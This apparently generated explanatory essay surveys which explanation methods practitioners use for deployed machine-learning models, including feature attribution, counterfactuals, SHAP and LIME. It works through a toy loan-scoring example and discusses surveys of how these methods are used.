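# Which types of explanation practitioners use for deployed machine-learning models, and why feature importance dominates

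## One loan decision explained in four ways

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer learns from past cases and uses to turn inputs into a prediction. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, insurers to price policies, and online platforms to find posts that break the rules. Practitioners use the term "features" for the inputs, such as a loan applicant's income or the number of payments she has missed. People who build the models, check them or are affected by their predictions often want to know why a model made a particular prediction. Explainable AI, a branch of computer science, supplies methods for answering that question.

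Organisations can explain a single prediction in four main ways. A feature attribution, which practitioners usually call feature importance, gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. An example-based explanation points to past cases, and a natural-language explanation gives reasons in sentences. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) asked people at about twenty organisations what they had used, offering these four types as prompts. Feature importance was by far the most common answer.

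### A lender small enough to check by hand

Take an invented lender that looks at three features: yearly income in thousands, debt ratio (debt payments as a percentage of income) and missed payments. It computes

score = 60 + 0.5 × (income − 40) − 0.5 × (debt ratio − 30) − 5 × (missed payments)

and takes off a further 10 points if the debt ratio is above 40 and the applicant has missed at least one payment. It approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 36, a debt ratio of 44 and one missed payment. Her income costs her 2 points, her debt ratio 7, the missed payment 5 and the combination of the two another 10. She scores 36, and the lender refuses her.

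Real credit models resemble this toy model in two ways. The nonprofit FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with large US banks, describes the same use of scores and cut-offs, in which a lender might automatically approve applicants who score 700 or above, automatically reject those below 600, and look more closely at everyone in between. Machine-learning models also pick up relationships like the one behind the extra 10-point penalty, where one feature matters only when another takes certain values. For example, a recent missed payment may signal much less risk on a credit line that the borrower hardly uses than on one in frequent use.

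The difference is in how many such rules there are and where they come from. A real lender trains its model on the records of past borrowers, including whether they repaid, and the training procedure searches for combinations that predict default. According to FinRegLab, a traditional model that treats groups of applicants separately usually has fewer than a dozen groups, while a machine-learning model may draw on hundreds of variations. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, trained a model on data from 6 million UK mortgages and plotted each borrower's interest rate against the predicted risk of default. The dots lay on a straight line for a simple linear model but formed a muddled scatter for the machine-learning model, and nobody could have written out that relationship in a single line of text, as above.

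A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, such as this applicant's 36. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. The toy lender's formula, with its extra rule, is a complete global explanation. Local explanations can also be combined into a global one. For example, Jung and Bracke averaged the drivers behind thousands of individual predictions and found that the age of the mortgage mattered most overall. This kind of ranking is a global feature importance. People use "feature importance" both for such rankings and for the attribution of a single decision, so a survey respondent who ticks that box may mean either.

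Some models are readable by design. A person can trace how a short decision tree, a small set of rules or a linear formula turns inputs into an output, so these models need no post-hoc explanation. Software computes that kind of explanation after training, for models that weren't built to be readable. The book chapter *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) notes that readable models can do about as well as opaque ones in many settings, especially with well-structured data. Firms still often choose opaque models because they predict better on the firms' data, take less manual preparation or come ready-made. Somebody also has to check whether a model described as readable really is, because FinRegLab points out that models sold as "inherently interpretable" can still involve complex mathematics.

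The vocabulary varies between authors. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses "interpretability" for how far a person can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how far a person can get reasons for its output. According to the paper, the US standards institute NIST nearly reverses these definitions.

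The toy lender is plainly a readable model, which makes it useful here: anyone can hold an explanation of its decision against the formula.

### Four explanations of the same refusal

A feature attribution shows which features moved a score and by how much. For this applicant, debt ratio contributes −12, missed payment −10 and income −2. These add up to −24, the difference between her score of 36 and the baseline score of 60. The baseline here is an applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments. Ten of the 24 points come from the combination of her debt ratio and missed payment, and the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, determines how to split them between the two features.

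The counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the loan to be approved: "With a debt ratio of 36 instead of 44, and everything else the same, we would have approved you." Producing it requires a search for a change that is both small and realistic, which is easy with three features and much harder with hundreds.

For an example-based explanation, the lender might write, "The past applicant most similar to you defaulted." That answers the question "Which earlier cases bear on this one?" An earlier case can bear on a decision because it resembles the applicant's or because it influenced the model during training, and these need not be the same case. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes a software toolkit from IBM, uses resemblance. Its credit demonstration includes a screen showing customers similar to an applicant called Robert and how each of them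 repaid.

The last type is a natural-language explanation, such as "We refused your application because your debts are high for your income and you have missed a payment." It answers the question "What is the reason, in words I can use?" Unlike the other types, it has to take its content from another source, often an attribution. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) presents one credit decision in three ways. The first is a list of scores from SHAP, a family of methods and a software library that approximates Shapley values: +0.13 for the amount of credit, −0.12 for the applicant's age of 22, and three smaller numbers, with positive scores pushing towards "bad risk". The second is a flat description that goes through the list in order. The third is a narrative in which the credit amount raises a concern, age acts as a counterweight,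 and renting "further softens" the worry. The narrative is much the easiest to follow, but it also adds a sequence of events that the scores do not contain.

Users' questions about a model only partly match these four types of explanation. The research behind *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* included interviews with 20 designers, which produced a bank of more than 50 user questions in nine categories. The chapter matches the "Why?" category with both attributions and similar past cases, and "How to be that?", asked by someone who wants a different outcome, with counterfactuals. Several other categories, such as how accurate the model is or what data went into it, fall outside all four types.

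Readers can go wrong by mistaking the answer to one question for the answer to another. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tests for this by showing people a local feature-importance chart for a test applicant, Alex, and asking whether the chart alone contains enough information to answer a series of questions. Would Alex's predicted score rise or fall if he had more loans? Is his on-time payment rate the most important factor for all applicants? What could he change to get a score of 50?

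In the toy lender example, someone who reads "debt ratio −12" as the most that a better debt ratio could earn will add 12 to the score of 36, get 48, and conclude that paying down debt cannot save the application. The counterfactual shows that it can, though the attribution is also correct. Lowering the debt ratio to 36 adds 14 points because it also removes the whole joint penalty, part of which the attribution had assigned to the missed payment.

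Counterfactuals are also easy to misread. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years and assumes, without noticing, that the advice will still hold when she is 34, which the explanation does not guarantee. Similarly, if the toy applicant gets her debt ratio down to 36 but misses a second payment on the way, she scores 45 and the lender refuses her again.

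### Whether the explanation matches the model

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that it should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. If the toy lender wrote to the applicant that her income was too low, the letter would sound plausible because she earns less than the baseline applicant, but income accounts for only 2 of the 24 points she lost. The example-based explanation may well be right that the most similar past applicant defaulted, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its decision, because the lender's formula never compares one applicant with another.

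Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's performance without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon do better because the highlights reveal which outputs to trust, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is out of reach, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

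An opaque model has no short formula to check an explanation against, so researchers test explanation methods on cases where they know the answer. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, used a simple linear rule to generate artificial data with 50,000 rows and 50 features. They trained four kinds of model on the data and ranked the features with four explainability methods, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near one input. When the features were independent, the rankings almost matched the true one. When the features were correlated, even mildly (a median correlation of about 0.2), agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it was negative in some of the 500 repetitions.

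These figures probably overstate how unfaithful the methods are. The test compared explanations with the rule that generated the data, but a model trained on correlated features may not have learned that rule. For example, it may rely on the loan amount when the monthly repayment actually determines the outcome. An explanation that reported this would score badly despite being faithful to the model. The result is stronger evidence against reading an attribution as a fact about borrowers.

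### Who reads the explanation

Five groups of readers recur in the literature. Engineers build the model and want to find its faults. Validators check it independently of the people who built it. FinRegLab explains that validators in a bank belong to the second of three "lines of defence", between the business staff who own the model and the internal auditors who review everyone else's work. Staff such as loan officers make decisions with the model's recommendation in front of them. The person affected may want to contest the decision or to find steps towards a better one, known as recourse. Regulators want evidence that the firm complies with the law.

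The label "end user" can refer to two of these groups. Bhatt and colleagues define it as whoever consumes the model's output or makes a decision based on it, which fits the loan officer. Elsewhere they use it for the people the model affects, which fits the applicant.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that regulators and auditors may demand a level of formal documentation that conflicts with the simplicity end users look for. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that developers, validators and regulators care more about global explanations, while individual customers care more about local ones. This is a sensible account of what each group needs, but a poor guide to who gets local explanations in practice. Bhatt and colleagues found that their main consumers were engineers, who used them to check models before release.

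*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper by IBM researchers, matches explanations to three people concerned with a bank loan. The loan officer sees similar past applicants, so that she can judge whether the model's recommendation is justified. The refused applicant wants to know what to change, so he gets a contrastive explanation, which is closely related to a counterfactual. A bank executive, who cares about the model's overall behavior, gets a simpler model that imitates the original. None of the three receives a plain list of feature scores, though the paper's classification includes SHAP and LIME.

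## Which explanation types interviews and surveys find in use

Organisations mostly produce feature scores, according to one set of interviews and two surveys, which measured different things. Bhatt and colleagues asked people what their organisations had deployed, Britain's financial regulators asked firms about their methods, and a group of machine-learning researchers asked individuals about a recent project. Feature scores came first in all three, but it is much harder to say how far ahead they were.

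### The 2020 interviews

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools. Fiddler Labs, which sells such tools, led those interviews to find out what the teams needed. All the study's findings about use come from the other thirty or so interviewees, who worked at about twenty organisations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works out good practice for the field.

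Roughly half of these organisations were businesses and half were universities or non-profits. About a third of the interviewees were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors, who talked about consulting work they had done with companies. The interviewers named all four types in their question, so interviewees didn't have to think of the rarer ones unaided.

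The paper lists eight deployments. Six use feature importance to explain models that predict whether borrowers will repay, assess insurance risk, catch malicious reviews, distribute cash, detect smiles in video of drivers, and judge the sentiment of users' posts. One uses counterfactuals to find errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people. The eighth uses adversarial perturbation, which searches for the smallest change that gets an image past a content filter. None uses example-based or natural-language explanations.

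The six feature-importance entries out of eight can't be read as a 75% usage rate. Bhatt and colleagues present the list as a selection, and it omits cases that their text mentions. For example, they name healthcare among the fields that use feature importance, but the only healthcare entry in the list is the counterfactual one. Some entries also seem to belong to the same organisation. The text describes one organisation that explains loan and cash-distribution decisions for financial institutions and flags malicious reviews for them, which matches three of the six feature-importance entries.

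The labels are also debatable. In the sentiment case, engineers were testing robustness. They scored the words of a post to choose which ones to alter, then looked for the fewest alterations that would flip the model's prediction. Bhatt and colleagues point out that software finds counterfactuals by a similar search. Another researcher could therefore sort the eight entries into five attributions and three searches for a change, which would leave feature importance in the lead by a smaller margin.

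Feature importance is also the most common type of explanation in the paper's summary of all its interviews with users, which is better evidence of its lead. Shapley values are the most common form of feature importance in that summary. The paper gives no count to support the summary.

Some of the cases used methods that the authors had helped to develop. The Medicare project used a faster version of a counterfactual method that two of them had worked on, and another author had co-developed Integrated Gradients, the attribution method behind the malicious-review flags. Professional contacts may well have brought these cases into the sample. If so, those contacts didn't favour only feature importance, since the list might otherwise have had no counterfactual entry.

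The gap between interest and use was widest for example-based explanations. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had more or less weight. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding the training cases that mattered to a prediction, but only one, in insurance, had deployed them. It struggled to get the results to customers because the computation was slow. The preference for influence functions applied only to this question, and the organisations may have cared more about other questions.

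The paper describes no deployment of natural-language explanations and doesn't discuss how they work. Their absence is the finding most likely to be out of date, because the interviews took place before 2020, when generating fluent text about an individual decision was much harder than it is now.

Nobody in the study reported deploying a global explanation either, though some had studied them in research. This is surprising, because a ranking of features across the whole model is one of the easiest explanations to produce. The study's definition of the term probably explains part of this. Bhatt and colleagues give more ambitious examples of global methods: extracting the concepts a model has learned, training a simpler model to imitate it, finding typical cases for each output, or mapping the shape of the data. An interviewee with a simple feature ranking on a dashboard might not have counted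 it as a global method.

The twenty data scientists without tools can't add to the usage count, but what they wanted helps explain it. One wondered whether 5 of the team's 60 features would do as well as all of them, and asked how to assign importance when one feature affects another. A different organisation could already measure how far each feature's values were drifting from those in the training data, and wanted to know which of the drifting features the model relied on. Financial firms wanted to check that small changes to the inputs didn't cause large jumps in the output.

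Feature scores are a natural response to most of these requests, which came from people building or checking models. Fewer requests were on behalf of customers. One company wanted to give customers reasons for underwriting decisions, and another needed explanations to answer complaints.

### The British survey of financial firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers a larger sample of 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. It is the third in a series of surveys run with the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK financial regulator. Three quarters of the firms were using AI, and 81% of those used an explainability method. The most popular methods were feature importance, at 72%, and SHAP, at 64%.

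The 81% is explicitly a share of the firms using AI, but the base for the other two figures is less clear. If they are also shares of the firms using AI, about 64 firms used feature importance and 57 used SHAP. If they are shares of only the firms that had an explainability method, the numbers fall to about 52 and 46. The first reading is more natural because the passage starts with firms using AI and doesn't mention a different base. The main result holds on either reading, since even on the second, 58% of AI-using firms had feature importance and 52% had SHAP.

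These two groups of firms overlap heavily. If all the percentages are shares of the same set of firms, as seems likely, then at least 55% of firms used both, because 72% and 64% add up to 136% but only 81% used any method.

More than half of the firms used three or more methods, so each of those firms had at least one besides feature importance and SHAP. The Bank of England gives no figures for these other methods, which could be further ways of scoring features, such as LIME, or could be counterfactuals or similar past cases. So although the survey is good evidence that feature scores are the most common type of explanation in British finance, it doesn't show that the other types are rare there.

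The survey also mixes local explanations with global ones. The bank describes feature importance as a general ranking of features, so the 72% mainly measures use of global feature importance rather than explanations of single decisions. The 64% for SHAP is a better but imperfect measure of local explanation, because firms can also average SHAP scores into a ranking. The survey doesn't separate firms that look at individual scores from firms that look only at the average.

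Another limit is that the survey counts firms, not models. The median firm using AI reported 9 uses of it, and the median for the largest UK banks was 39. A bank that ran SHAP on one of its 39 systems would count the same as a bank that ran it on all of them. Firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance, and operations and IT accounted for more uses than any other business area. These figures are not enough to calculate what share of lending decisions came with a feature score.

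A firm could have an explanation method and still not feel that it understood its systems. Among firms using AI or planning to, 34% reported a complete understanding of the technologies they used and 46% a partial one. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers, which made up a third of all uses. More than half of the firms rated transparency and explainability as a medium or large constraint on adopting AI.

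The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), doesn't show whether feature scores were becoming more common. It lists "explainability tools" as a single item among six ways to check a model, next to techniques such as data-quality validation. It is more useful as evidence of who answers these surveys. The regulators sent out 168 questionnaires and got 71 back. The response rate was 70% among firms the Bank approached and 21% among those the FCA approached. The sample leaned towards large firms, and no small fintech firms or start-ups replied. The regulators warned that firms already working with machine learning may have been more likely to respond. Similar biases could have affected the 2024 sample.

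The Bank of England published a fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) puts adoption at 86%, up from 75%. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, about 100 firms completed the questionnaire and 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood those suppliers' systems in depth, and about four in five relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

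These changes make the 2024 shares harder to apply to later years. The most common type of model that year was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and accounted for 32% of uses. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, accounted for 10%. A list of feature scores suits a model that turns a row of numbers into a credit score. The features are much less obvious when an agent reads a customer's email, looks up an account and drafts a reply. Even if the number of firms running SHAP on their credit models holds steady, the share of their AI that SHAP can usefully explain could fall.

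### The 2026 survey of individual users

The most detailed breakdown by type comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that researchers should spend less effort inventing explanation methods and more working out what explanations are for. To support this argument, they surveyed 43 people about a recent project and separately reviewed the research literature. Nine had used only models that are readable by design, so the main results cover the other 34, who had used post-hoc methods.

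Respondents could choose more than one type. Some options fall outside the four types described so far. Concept-based explanations describe a model's behaviour through ideas that people recognise, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra, instead of through individual inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a neural network. Data attribution traces a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it, which is only half of example-based explanation. The other half is finding similar cases.

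| Type of explanation | Share of 34 users of post-hoc methods | Share of 617 research papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | 70.6% (24 people) | 18% |
| Concept-based | 29.4% (10) | 31% |
| Counterfactual | 26.5% (9) | no question asked |
| Based on a language model | 23.5% (8) | no question asked |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 11.8% (4) | 19% |
| Data attribution | 8.8% (3) | under 3% |

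Feature attribution's lead holds up despite the small sample. If the 34 people were a random draw from all users of post-hoc methods, a standard 95% interval would put the true share for feature attribution between 54% and 83%, compared with 17% to 46% for concept-based explanations and 15% to 43% for counterfactuals. The order below first place means very little, because the counts for concept-based explanations and counterfactuals differ by one person, as do those for counterfactuals and explanations based on a language model.

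The 34 respondents were not a random sample, however, and a more serious problem is that 24 of them (70.6%) worked in academia and only six in industry. The number who chose feature attribution was also 24, and because Moshkovitz and colleagues don't break the answers down by employer, all of those 24 could in principle have been academics. The question also asked which methods people "did use / study", which covers a doctoral student who tests SHAP on a public dataset as well as an engineer who runs it on live insurance claims. Only three of the 34 gave compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations, which suggests a group quite unlike the banks and insurers in the British survey.

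These percentages also depend on who is counted. The main figures leave out the nine people who had avoided the need for a post-hoc explanation, which is reasonable for a study of post-hoc methods. But a manager deciding how to make a model understandable can also choose one that is readable by design. Among all 43 respondents, the share for feature attribution falls to 56%, and readable models come second at 42%, with some respondents using them alongside post-hoc methods.

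The 24 mentions of feature attribution were also spread over 16 different techniques. Shapley values were the most common form of feature importance in the 2020 interviews, and about two thirds of the British firms used SHAP, but nothing in the 2026 survey suggests similar agreement on one technique. Two people who both report using feature attribution can have software that defines a feature's contribution differently and gives different answers for the same case.

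Eight of the 34 participants hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct. Five of them expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what they already believed, and the other three weren't sure. Fifteen participants said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, about three quarters said the methods had helped moderately or significantly with their goals, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Moshkovitz and colleagues are cautious about this enthusiasm because people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and because earlier research had found practitioners who were keen on explanations they misunderstood.

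### How practice differs from research

The literature review gives some reason to doubt that practitioners use feature scores because researchers focus on them, at least for recent research. Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. It classed 31% of the papers as mainly about concept-based explanations, 19% as mainly about mechanistic interpretability and 18% as mainly about feature attribution.

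The 18% is not directly comparable with the survey's 70.6%. Respondents could choose several types for one project, while the review classified papers by their main topic, so the 18% would exclude papers that used feature scores only as a supporting tool. Comparing how the types rank is fairer. More than twice as many users chose feature attribution as chose concept-based explanations, but papers on concept-based explanations clearly outnumbered those on feature attribution. The different counting methods could explain part of this reversal, but probably not all of it.

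The reversal could also have explanations other than researchers ignoring what practitioners want. Feature attribution is an older line of work, and people can keep using a method long after it stops being a promising subject for a new paper. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, so the review measures where researchers are trying to develop new methods. Much of the work on the insides of neural networks also aims at scientific understanding, not at helping people who use models in their jobs, such as loan officers.

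To check the language model's classification, the researchers drew 25 pairs of a paper and a question at random and answered the questions by hand. They agreed with the model on 22 of the 25 (88%). That is roughly one check for each of the 20 questions, far too few to show whether the model was good at recognising feature attribution. The share also varied by conference, from 11% of the explainability papers at one to 25% at another. In a smaller check on 2025 papers, it was 23% at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and 9% at ACL, a language-processing one. The gap of one percentage point between mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution is therefore too small to support a ranking of the two.

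None of the 20 questions covered counterfactuals or natural-language explanations, so users and papers can't be compared on them. Data attribution came last among both users and papers. Since few of the papers were about it, its rarity in practice is hard to explain by firms neglecting an active research field.

### What the three counts establish together

Each sample leans towards a different group: members of one AI non-profit in the 2020 interviews, large regulated financial firms in the British survey, and academics in the 2026 survey. A peculiarity of any one group could explain why feature scores came first in that sample, but three separate peculiarities are very unlikely to have produced the same result.

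The British survey is especially helpful because the regulators asked about AI in general, so firms with no interest in explanation had as much reason to reply as any others. The other two studies were about explanation and probably attracted people who cared about it. It is fairly certain that feature scores are the most common type, at least in finance and among people who work with explanation methods.

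The size of feature importance's lead over counterfactuals is hard to establish. Only the 2026 survey gives a number for counterfactuals. The 2020 interviews contain one clear deployment of them, and the British report gives no figure. The survey counted 24 people for feature scores and 9 for counterfactuals, but its respondents were mostly academics, so the ratio doesn't show that firms such as banks use feature scores three times as often. A change over time is just as hard to establish. Natural-language explanations went from no listed deployments in 2020 to eight people in 2026, which fits the spread of language models, but the two studies asked different kinds of people and the later one counted study as well as use.

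None of the figures measures how often the person affected by a decision sees an explanation. In the eight deployments from 2020, the readers were engineers, loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. Ten of the 34 respondents in 2026 had non-experts in mind, a category that could include loan applicants but also volunteers in an experiment. The British figures cover the methods firms use, regardless of who reads the results. If the toy lender's engineers ran SHAP on every refusal but kept the charts to themselves and sent applicants only a one-line rejection, the lender would still count as a user of feature attribution.

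## How feature attribution works and what its scores leave out

The toy applicant scored 24 points less than the baseline applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt ratio of 30 and no missed payments. Ten of those points come from a penalty that applies only when an applicant has both a high debt ratio and a missed payment, so they are hard to assign to one feature. SHAP divides these points using the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for splitting a group's winnings among its members.

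### Splitting the 24 points

The Shapley calculation starts with the baseline applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how far the score moves at each step. If the debt ratio changes first, it lowers the score by 7 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 15, which includes the penalty for having both. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers the score by 5 points and the debt ratio by 17. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces across every possible order.

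| Order of the swaps | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, debt ratio, missed payment | −2 | −7 | −15 |
| Income, missed payment, debt ratio | −2 | −17 | −5 |
| Debt ratio, income, missed payment | −2 | −7 | −15 |
| Debt ratio, missed payment, income | −2 | −7 | −15 |
| Missed payment, income, debt ratio | −2 | −17 | −5 |
| Missed payment, debt ratio, income | −2 | −17 | −5 |
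| Average (Shapley value) | −2 | −12 | −10 |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods, give the general formula for the value φᵢ of feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and |S| is the number in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the debt ratio, the formula gives

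(1/3)(53 − 60) + (1/6)(51 − 58) + (1/6)(38 − 55) + (1/3)(36 − 53) = −12.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which we can apply to the 10-point penalty. Additivity lets us treat the score as a sum of parts and divide each part separately, so we can divide the penalty on its own. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that makes no difference gets nothing, so income gets no share of the penalty. Symmetry requires equal shares for features with interchangeable roles, and efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole. The debt ratio and the missed payment therefore get 5 points each.

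Symmetry is less clearly the right rule for explaining a model than for dividing winnings among people. For example, a lender that introduced the penalty to deter heavily indebted borrowers from missing payments might reasonably attribute all 10 points to the missed payment.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and extended Shapley's result to a class of methods, including LIME, that explain an output as a base value plus one number per feature. The paper showed that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the base value and the feature numbers add up to the output (local accuracy), an absent feature gets zero (missingness), and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination (consistency).

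The proof assumes we know what the model would output if a feature were absent. A credit model usually can't run without an income value, so somebody has to choose a substitute. The axioms don't specify which value to use, and many of the problems described below come from that choice.

### Cutting the cost

Each additional feature doubles the number of possible combinations, so three features have 8 and twenty have about a million. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond twenty features. The data scientist in the 2020 interviews who had 60 features would face about a billion billion combinations for every applicant.

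Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed, works with any model and tries only a sample of the feature combinations. For each one, it runs the model on a hybrid applicant with real values for the features in the combination and baseline values for the rest. It then fits a linear formula to the results, and the formula's coefficients, one per feature, are the estimated Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found the weighting for this fit that would make the coefficients equal the exact Shapley values if the software tried every combination. Combinations with very few or nearly all of the features get the most weight.

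The weighting also makes the coefficients add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, so a run with too few combinations can produce poor estimates for individual features that still add up to the correct total.

Tree SHAP calculates exact values for models built from many decision trees. It can skip most combinations of features because a tree checks only a few features to make each prediction. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), exact calculation used to take time proportional to T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the maximum number of end points in a tree and M the number of features. Tree SHAP replaces 2^M with D², where D is the maximum depth of a tree. With 20 features and a depth of 6, this factor falls from about a million to 36. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) adds that the exact values credit features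 impartially, regardless of their depth in the tree.

### LIME, integrated gradients and heatmaps

LIME needs no baseline applicant. It generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies that resemble her most. It then fits a simple linear model to the results and reports the coefficients.

Those coefficients depend on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose LIME varied only the toy applicant's debt ratio of 44. If the copies had debt ratios between 42 and 46, the fitted line would fall by 0.5 points for each percentage point of debt. If they were spread evenly from 34 to 54, some would not incur the penalty that applies above 40, and the line would fall by about 1.1 points. Both coefficients are valid, but a reader who sees only one can't tell which range produced it.

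Integrated gradients suits neural networks, whose outputs change smoothly. It follows a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, measures how steeply the output changes with each feature along the way, and multiplies the average steepness by the total change in that feature. Like Shapley values, the results add up to the difference between the two outputs. The method wouldn't work on the toy lender, because the penalty is applied in a single jump, which the steepness measurements miss. The scores would be −2, −7 and −5, leaving out 10 of the 24 points. Tree models have the same problem because their outputs change only in jumps.

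For images, each pixel can count as a feature, and software displays the scores as a heatmap over the image. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually work with patches of pixels and test a patch by replacing it with the average colour around it.

### Scores in two organisations

Bhatt and colleagues describe how two of the organisations they interviewed used these methods. Organisation A explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. Before a launch, risk analysts review Shapley values to check that the model relies on the same features a person would. Loan officers and other decision-makers also see the explanations, and customer support staff can use them to answer questions, but applicants don't see them directly. Organisation A had also tried LIME but found that LIME's explanations were often counterintuitive.

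Staff see the scores as percentages, in statements like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". In this format, the toy applicant's refusal would be attributed 50% to her debt ratio, 42% to her missed payment and 8% to her income. The percentages don't show how many points she lost or how far she was from the cut-off. An applicant to another lender who lost 3, 2.5 and 0.5 points from the same baseline would get the same percentages but score 54 and receive the loan.

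Organisation B detects facial expressions in video of drivers. Its engineers used heatmaps to check that a smile detector was using the mouth, and on very small datasets they could work out why it detected smiles that weren't there. They couldn't do this at scale, because an engineer can look through the heatmaps for one video but not for the organisation's 100 million frames. Its vice president of AI said that combining heatmaps across videos yielded little information. A given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next, so its average score means nothing. Organisation A could plan to average its Shapley values because a feature such as income means the same thing for every applicant. Organisation B considered grouping similar heatmaps automatically, but people would still have had to label each group.

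Bhatt and colleagues also list how organisations judged their explanations. Three of the six feature-importance deployments, including the one on loan repayment, used completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. SHAP and integrated gradients both have this property by design, so checking for it can reveal a programming error but not a misleading explanation.

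### What the toy applicant can't learn from her scores

The missed payment has an attribution score of −10, but removing it from her record would add 15 points, bringing her to 51, enough to get the loan. This would remove the whole penalty, just as lowering her debt ratio would. No applicant actually loses 10 points for a missed payment. The −10 is an average of the 5 points an applicant with a low debt ratio loses and the 15 points an applicant with a high debt ratio loses.

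Income has the smallest attribution score, −2, but raising it could also reverse the decision. If her debt ratio stayed at 44, she would need an income of 64. But the ratio is a percentage of her income, so it would fall as her income rose. Her debt payments are about 15.8 thousand a year, so raising her income from 36 to 40 would lower the ratio to 39.6. That would remove the debt-ratio penalty and raise her score by 14.2 points to 50.2, enough for approval. The −2 measures the same change in income, but it leaves out the effect on her debt ratio because attribution changes one input while holding the others fixed, and the model has no information about how one input affects another.

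Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that importance weights of this kind don't explain decisions, partly because a feature can contribute heavily to a score without affecting the decision based on it. In one example, the decision is yes for any score of 1 or more, and a case with three features scores 22. The Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so the third feature looks the most important. Without it the score would be 2, and the decision would still be yes.

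Computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, with approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, does not fully solve the problem, because very different decision rules can produce the same values. For the toy applicant, the values are −0.5 for the debt ratio, −0.5 for the missed payment and 0 for income. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show this with three rules that all give 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Under the first, the decision changes only if both features with nonzero weights change. Under the second, changing either one is enough. Under the third, changing any one of the three features reverses the decision, including the feature with a weight of zero, whose positive and negative effects cancel out in the average.

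They found the same pattern in real data. They trained a model on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they treated only the loan amount and income as changeable, and SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5. Replacing either with its average value would have led to approval. When they lowered the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes to be approved, but the weights did not change.

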